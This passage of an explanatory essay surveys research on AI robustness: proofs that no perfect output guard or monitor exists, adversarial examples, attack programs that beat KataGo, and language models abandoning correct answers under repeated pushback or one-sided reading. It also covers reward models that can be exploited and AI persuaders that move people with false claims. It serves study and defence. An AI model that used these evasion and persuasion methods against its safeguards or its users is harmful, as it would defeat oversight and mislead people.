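Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a sounder version of the claim in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs and call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if some program that always finishes can decide which outputs the policy forbids. The rule about the word "bomb" meets this condition, but a rule against false statements of arithmetic doesn't, and neither does a rule against programs that would ever perform a certain action when run.

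For policies like these, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could attach a list of corrections and get a program that decides the policy, which is impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly concludes that no guardrail between an AI agent and a computer can block every dangerous program and no safe ones, if "dangerous" depends on what a program does.

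This result shows that mistakes must exist, but Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum for a guard's average error. In principle, a guard could be right about every output of up to a million characters and make all its mistakes on longer ones. A guard could also let nothing harmful through by blocking everything, but then it would block permitted outputs too. Amer and colleagues point out that these may include a warning that somebody needs.

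We can avoid part of the problem by monitoring a program as it runs instead of judging its text. No program can predict in every case whether another program will ever delete a file. But a monitor that checks each action before it happens can stop the program when it tries to delete one. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy has an exact monitor whenever a program can decide which finite sequences of actions the policy forbids.

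### A question that an accurate system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- It is accurate, so it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- Some people trust it, which means they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at a human level, so it has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

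Suppose the system's task is to say whether a program always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, G, that takes as input another program and a record of the system's work on it. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "always finishes", G runs the other program on G's own input and then gives a different output. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If the system is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs only programs that the system has correctly judged to always finish. But the system can never give that verdict on G. If it did, we could give G its own text and the record of the verdict, and G would have to produce an output different from its own, which is impossible. The verdict "doesn't always finish" would be false, so the system can only answer "don't know". A person who trusts the system can follow this argument and conclude that G always finishes, so she solves a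 problem that the system can't.

This is the diagonal argument again, except that the system can now avoid a wrong answer by abstaining. Anyone who has the system's program can write the hard input, but the only harm is a missing answer, since the system hasn't been tricked into a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Here too, the system has to leave some programs undecided that a person who trusts it could settle.

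The person has an advantage over the system only because her proof assumes that the system is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, G may run forever. A second AI system that made the same assumption could give her answer too, but it would face another version of G written against it. Unlike the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human minds can do things that no machine can. They mention a standard objection to that view, which is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

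Unlike most arguments of this kind, Panigrahy and Sharan's also has a version with a time limit. If the limit is a million steps, for example, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish in time, but an accurate system can't give that answer unless it runs for nearly a million steps itself. Another version allows the system to give probabilities that are off by up to 25 percentage points. Even then, there is a program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases, and that such a system might solve a vast number of other problems.

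### A correct update and a wrong label

The trolled mathematician is manipulated even though she updates correctly on true statements, while the classifier mislabels an altered picture. The effects of the troll's theorems also add up, whereas one altered picture has no effect on how the classifier labels the next.

Fixing adversarial examples wouldn't prevent trolling, or vice versa. The trolling theorem is about reasoners that never misread a proof, so better reading can't help them. It depends on the fact that no program can sort theorems from anti-theorems, while people can easily tell pandas from gibbons in pictures.

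Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If nobody changes them afterwards, the model learns nothing from one conversation to the next. But within a conversation, everything said so far is part of the input and can affect the next answer. So someone could show the model one selected truth after another, and its answers might drift as the mathematician's beliefs did.

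The trolling theorem doesn't establish whether machine learning models will always be manipulable, because it assumes coherent probabilities and exact Bayesian updates, and a language model needn't have either. The limited length of a conversation is little protection by itself, since a troll may need only about ten theorems. But the effect ends with the conversation, unless someone keeps the text or trains a model on it.

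Developers do retrain their models after people find new attacks. The model and its developers together then resemble a learner in a repeated game, because past attacks affect what the model does next. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, mentions a related risk in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). A system that keeps learning while people use it can learn to resist attacks, but attackers also gain some influence over its training data.

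### Why small changes fool a classifier

Most explanations of adversarial examples don't involve logic. An image that fools one model often fools others, sometimes into giving the same wrong label. This is evidence against the early guess that adversarial examples come from overfitting, where a classifier learns accidental quirks of its training data, because different models should then have different quirks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 blog post, discusses this objection and two better-supported explanations.

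One is about geometry. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so it had to mislabel some points on the spheres.

For example, suppose each point has 500 coordinates, whose squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. A classifier adds 1.2 times the sum of the first 250 squares to 0.4 times the sum of the other 250, and answers "inner" if the total is below 1. For a random point, each group contributes about half of the sum of the squares. The total is then about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so the classifier labels both correctly. It mislabels an inner point only if the first group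 contributes more than three quarters of the sum. This happens to fewer than one random point in a trillion, which is too rare for random testing to find. Yet nearly every inner point is about 0.26 away from a mislabelled one, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

The other explanation, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that classifiers learn patterns that do help to predict the label but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, and ordinary training doesn't stop classifiers from using them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier only on adversarial examples, labelling each image with the wrong answer that an earlier model had given for it. For example, if the earlier model had mistaken an altered bird for a bicycle, the image was labelled "bicycle". The labels would look wrong to a person, but the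 new classifier did well on unaltered photographs. It seems to have learned patterns that the alterations had added and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

More recent work looks at how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. If it stores three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, switching on one lowers the reading for each of the others by half as much. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but doesn't show that it is necessary. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this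 with Ilyas's account. In small test models, training against adversarial examples made the network drop its fragile features, leaving fewer to share the neurons.

Computational hardness may also help explain why models can be manipulated. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a robust classifier might exist, and the data might be enough to identify it, but no fast algorithm could find it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which prompts that lead to harmful outputs are easy to generate, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from innocent prompts.

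Unlike the arguments from Gödel, Ball and colleagues' result covers both how easy bad inputs are to find and the harm they do. But the researchers designed the models for the proof and concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived, so the result doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way. It also concerns filters outside the model, and leaves open whether a model could recognise and refuse bad inputs itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's safety has to come partly from inside the model.

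None of these explanations is generally accepted. The first superposition paper said so in 2025, and Elimadi still called the question open in 2026. If the cause is fragile features or a lack of data, better training might solve much of the problem. A geometric cause may be harder to fix, because Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018 that adversarial examples are unavoidable in certain classification problems on spheres and cubes.

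### Does capability bring robustness?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether larger models would solve the problem. Yudkowsky expected that any classifier produced by ordinary training would keep odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger model and more data than classifying most images correctly. He expected adversarial training to work given enough of both.

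Adversarial training finds the small changes to each training image that most increase the classifier's error, and trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the changes that still fooled the classifier were mostly large enough for a person to see, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. Guy Gaziv and colleagues later altered photographs to fool classifiers trained this way, then showed the photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, but they altered people's answers too, while random changes of the same size did not.

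These results suggest that adversarial training makes classifiers see more like people do, and that people have adversarial examples too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, whose author claims no expertise, takes Gaziv's result as a sign that Christiano might be right. A commenter replied that adversarial training only patches symptoms. Adversarial training also requires someone to specify in advance which changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each. This is fairly easy for small changes to a photograph, but much harder when the question is whether a plan would have good consequences.

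FAR.AI was more pessimistic in 2023. It argued that robustness might keep lagging behind capability, partly because making models more robust had made them less accurate. One of the best robust image classifiers of 2022 got 84% of unaltered photographs right, a score ordinary classifiers had reached in 2018. By 2022, the best ordinary classifier got 91%. The robust one was guaranteed to get 77.8% right despite very small changes to the photographs, but only 54.6% despite changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see. FAR.AI also pointed to Go programs that play far better than any person and still lose to opponents trained to beat them.

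FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These estimates are subjective and more than three years old.

It also conceded that more capable models are often more robust and that training on more data helps. The important question is whether robustness or capability improves faster as models grow, and in 2023 FAR.AI knew of no measurements that settled this. Defenders sometimes win in the end, as seems to have happened in cryptography, where people broke one cipher after another for centuries but the standard adopted in 2001 has so far held up. Human-level intelligence is not enough to prevent manipulation, though, since some cult members have given up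 their possessions, their freedom and even their lives.

Millière argued in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that language models are exploitable because they lack the reasoning needed to weigh conflicting norms. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms sometimes conflict. If a person has promised to meet a friend but could prevent a serious accident on the way, they can weigh the two duties and break the promise. Millière thinks that a language model instead follows whichever norm the wording of the prompt emphasizes most, so the person writing the prompt can control which norm the model follows.

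On this view, getting better at mathematics or programming won't make a model robust. Millière's evidence is that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, remained vulnerable. R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. He thinks training models to reason about their safety rules before answering is more promising, although o1 already had some training of this kind.

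His diagnosis fits those failures well, but the remedy may not be enough. People can weigh conflicting norms, and con artists still deceive them. Millière replies that this usually happens when stress, haste or distraction gets in the way of careful thought, and that AI systems don't have these weaknesses. But the trolled mathematician was manipulated even though she thought carefully and made no mistakes.

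## What happens when capable AI systems are put under adversarial pressure?

Some AI systems that outperform every human at a task still fail badly when an adversary looks for their weaknesses. Go provides the clearest evidence, because wins are easy to count and nobody doubts how well the best programs play. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program refines these guesses by searching through possible continuations. Go programmers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

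### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its reply. This gave the attacker some of the advantage of the diagonal opponent, who runs a copy of his target's program before he moves.

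The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking KataGo into passing, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker against the version with the rule, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker also beat the original version.

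| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo therefore used about 2,400 times as much search and still lost most of its games. (With only 50 games, the last two percentages could easily be off by ten points.)

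The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. In these games, KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the trick to beat several other top Go programs.

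In theory, idealised self-play training approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can do better than break even. KataGo's training evidently stopped well short of that. It trained on a huge number of games, but its only opponent was a copy of itself, and training gave that copy no incentive to try the ring trick.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it then used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

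In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence and tested two others. KataGo's developers had continued their special training, adding new positions as people found them. A new attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

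For the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time, at least when it searched a little. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made this attack much harder.

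The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that such a network might never learn to judge large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it played about as well as top professionals. A new attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network can't be the whole explanation.

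KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this work, that the new attacker and the one that beat the transformer both still used rings. The rings look much alike to a person, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think a Go program might become secure if it trained against a large and varied enough collection of attacks, or if it kept learning while attackers searched for its weaknesses. In their tests the defender stayed fixed while the attacker trained, which favours the attacker. Wang and colleagues concede that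 Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. All these tests date from 2022 to 2024, and later programs may have overcome the problem.

### "Are you sure?"

Repeating a short message can make some language models abandon correct answers, and it is much simpler than training a program to manipulate them. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, a series of questions and followed each with the same message nine times in a row. The message contained no information about the question. When it was "You are wrong", the share of correct answers fell from 31.5% to 19.1% at the lowest point. "Are you sure?" reduced it from 31.6% to 26.8%.

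Reasoning models usually do better. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine of them on multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they gave it eight challenges in random order. Some only expressed doubt, while others proposed a wrong answer, claimed expertise or said that most people disagreed. Here are five of the models.

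| Model | Questions it first got right | Share on which it never changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 60% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 48% |

Claude 4.5 gave the most correct first answers but was the least steady, so knowing the answer and sticking to it seem to be fairly separate abilities. In every model, the most common lapse was to give wrong answers for at least two rounds and then return to the right one.

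All nine models except Claude 4.5 were steadier than GPT-4o, an older non-reasoning model, on a score that counts early mistakes more heavily. This is some evidence that reasoning helps, but GPT-4o was the only model used for comparison. The newer models may also have been steadier because of other changes in their training.

Li and colleagues report that proposing a specific wrong answer worked well against all the models, while claiming to be an expert worked least well. Their failure counts support the first finding somewhat less clearly. They attribute 155 failures to the message that proposed a wrong answer and 338 to two messages that only expressed doubt or disagreement, an average of 169 each.

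An objection can be a good reason to reconsider an answer. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its answer (odds of 9 to 1), and users object to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones. One objection should reduce the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the same person objects again without giving a reason, the second objection adds almost no evidence. But if the model treats it as independent evidence, the odds fall to 9 to 16, or 36%, and the model changes its answer. Repetition alone can then have much the same effect as the troll's supply of new theorems.

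We don't know whether models reason anything like this. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) suggest a simpler explanation, that training encourages models to agree with users. They cite a 2023 study by Anthropic researchers which found that people who rate models' answers sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings may give up a correct answer because agreeing with users was rated highly during training.

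### Corrected or misled?

Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score, even though no one could correct its mistakes. We therefore also need to know how a model responds when someone challenges its wrong answers.

Saadat and Nemzer count the two kinds of change separately. They asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged the answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers under this pressure, while others resisted it well. Differences in the models' initial accuracy didn't fully explain why some resisted better than others.

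*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports tests of nine models using persuasive arguments instead of bare objections. Some arguments supported the right answer and others a wrong one. After three rounds of misleading arguments on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases, and it was the best of the nine. The first argument had a particularly large effect.

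GPT-4o did far better in Li and colleagues' comparison, where it averaged 91% accuracy over the eight rounds. The two tests used different questions and measures, so we can't measure the difference exactly. But it suggests that arguing for a wrong answer is much more likely to mislead a model than repeatedly expressing doubt. This makes the problem harder to solve, since a model that ignored arguments would also ignore good ones.

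### Reading one side

A model's answers can also shift when nobody is trying to change them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political questions, such as gun control and banning single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and answered the questions again.

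Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. The answers generally moved towards the politics of the text. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts either had most of their effect early or had none. The models mostly leaned progressive at the start, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

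When the models did their own research on similar topics instead, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers. Geng and colleagues think this may be because research programs tend to keep short excerpts and summaries, so the model never has a whole one-sided book in its context.

They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a political view. These choices changed too, but not always by the same amount as the stated opinions. After doing research, for example, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated opinions but 9.9% of its choices, so asking only for its opinions would have missed most of the change.

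The shift may come more from a text's general outlook than from its facts and arguments about a particular question. In a smaller test with two models and ten questions, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each question, up to 200 at a time. Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. But the researchers chose which sentences to hide by a rough measure of similarity in meaning, so they may have left relevant arguments in place.

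In trolling, by contrast, the reasoner updates on the content of each theorem. These political questions also have no agreed right answers, so we can't say that a model made a mistake when it changed its answer. Someone who chooses what a model reads may also influence its advice on other matters, and its user may not notice. Geng and colleagues tested the models immediately after the reading, so they don't know how long the shifts last.

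### Does more thinking time help?

Letting KataGo search longer before each move helped it only gradually against the ring trick. Results for language models are more encouraging. In an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computing power while answering. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

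The models became more robust to a variety of attacks as they reasoned for longer, and in many cases the attacker's success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions where extra reasoning didn't make the models more reliable. The researchers also explored new attacks aimed specifically at reasoning models.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning can also make smaller models with public weights more robust, provided the attacker sees only the final answer. If the attacker can also see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust.

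Suppose each step of a model's reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of revealing something it shouldn't, and the model always removes such material from its final answer. An attacker who sees only the answer finds none of it, while one who sees every step has about a 10% chance of finding something in 100 steps and about a 63% chance in 1,000. Real steps aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but a longer record does give an attacker more to look through.

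Extra thinking also seems to help most when the model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more the more closely the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, developers could get more protection from the same amount of thinking by first training the model a little on examples of attacks. KataGo may be another example, because its network misjudges rings and its search therefore has to look far ahead to discover the danger.

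Long reasoning may also make a model too confident. Li and colleagues found almost no relation between how confident their reasoning models were and whether they were right. They then tried a defence that had worked for ordinary language models, which adds the model's own confidence to the conversation to help it keep its surer answers. The defence failed for the reasoning models, and inserting random confidence levels worked better than using the models' own.

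### When one model persuades another

Geng and colleagues also had models argue with each other for up to ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused on safety grounds. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases after a debate in which each side tried to convince the other, and in 72.7% when its partner tried to persuade it with relevant facts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

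GPT-5 was a highly capable model at the time, so ability alone doesn't make a model hard to persuade. But this doesn't show that its partners misled it. Claude often refused the doubtful requests, which tended to convince the other model that the requests might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have been improvements.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested how a persuader's ability matters by having different models try to change the opinions of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a seven-point scale. Larger models were generally more persuasive. In a single round, the average shift ranged from almost zero to 0.23 points. With three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 achieved a shift of 1.27 points, so a persuader that can adapt to the replies has a considerable advantage. Because the only listener was a weak model, the experiment doesn't show how well a strong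 one would have resisted.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) tested models as both persuaders and targets of persuasion, and found a different pattern. The most persuasive models, including Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its beliefs but was only moderately persuasive. Its resistance is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results, where it gave up 40% of its correct answers at least once. How easily a model changes its position seems to depend a good deal on how it is tested.

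These weaknesses matter most when one model supervises another. In a common training method, a "reward model" scores another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, training will tend to produce those answers, even if nobody intends to deceive the reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of such exploitation as high. It rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only inspect a model, because training doesn't directly reward the model for fooling them. These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements from 2023.

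### Persuading people

Language models can also change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. Half the conversations lasted less than 14 minutes.

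The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
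| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive and were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

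The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the more claims the persuaders made, the more they changed opinions.

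This fits earlier research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes large experiments from 2025 which found that the amount of factual content mattered more than model size or tailoring arguments to the listener. Studies disagree about how much tailoring helps. Size may still matter up to a point. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models were more persuasive, and one suggesting that the effect levels off.

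The AI resembled Yudkowsky's clever arguer, except that some of its claims were false. Whether participants thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

An ideal reasoner would allow for a speaker being bound to argue one side, and wouldn't expect to change its view on average. The participants moved an average of about 13 points towards the AI's side. They may still have made some allowance, because persuaders argued for only one side of each issue and the debaters had chosen proposals they thought they could argue for well, so some participants may have learned good reasons they hadn't known. It would be more worrying if the same AI could move similar people equally far in the opposite direction. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention separate experiments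 in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and others in which it persuaded them to adopt some.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence.

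Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy discussions. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the people in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

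The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and little was at stake. People might respond differently to someone they know, or when making an expensive decision. Many people now talk to AI systems every week, and a single conversation is a poor model of that. Hackenburg and colleagues don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.
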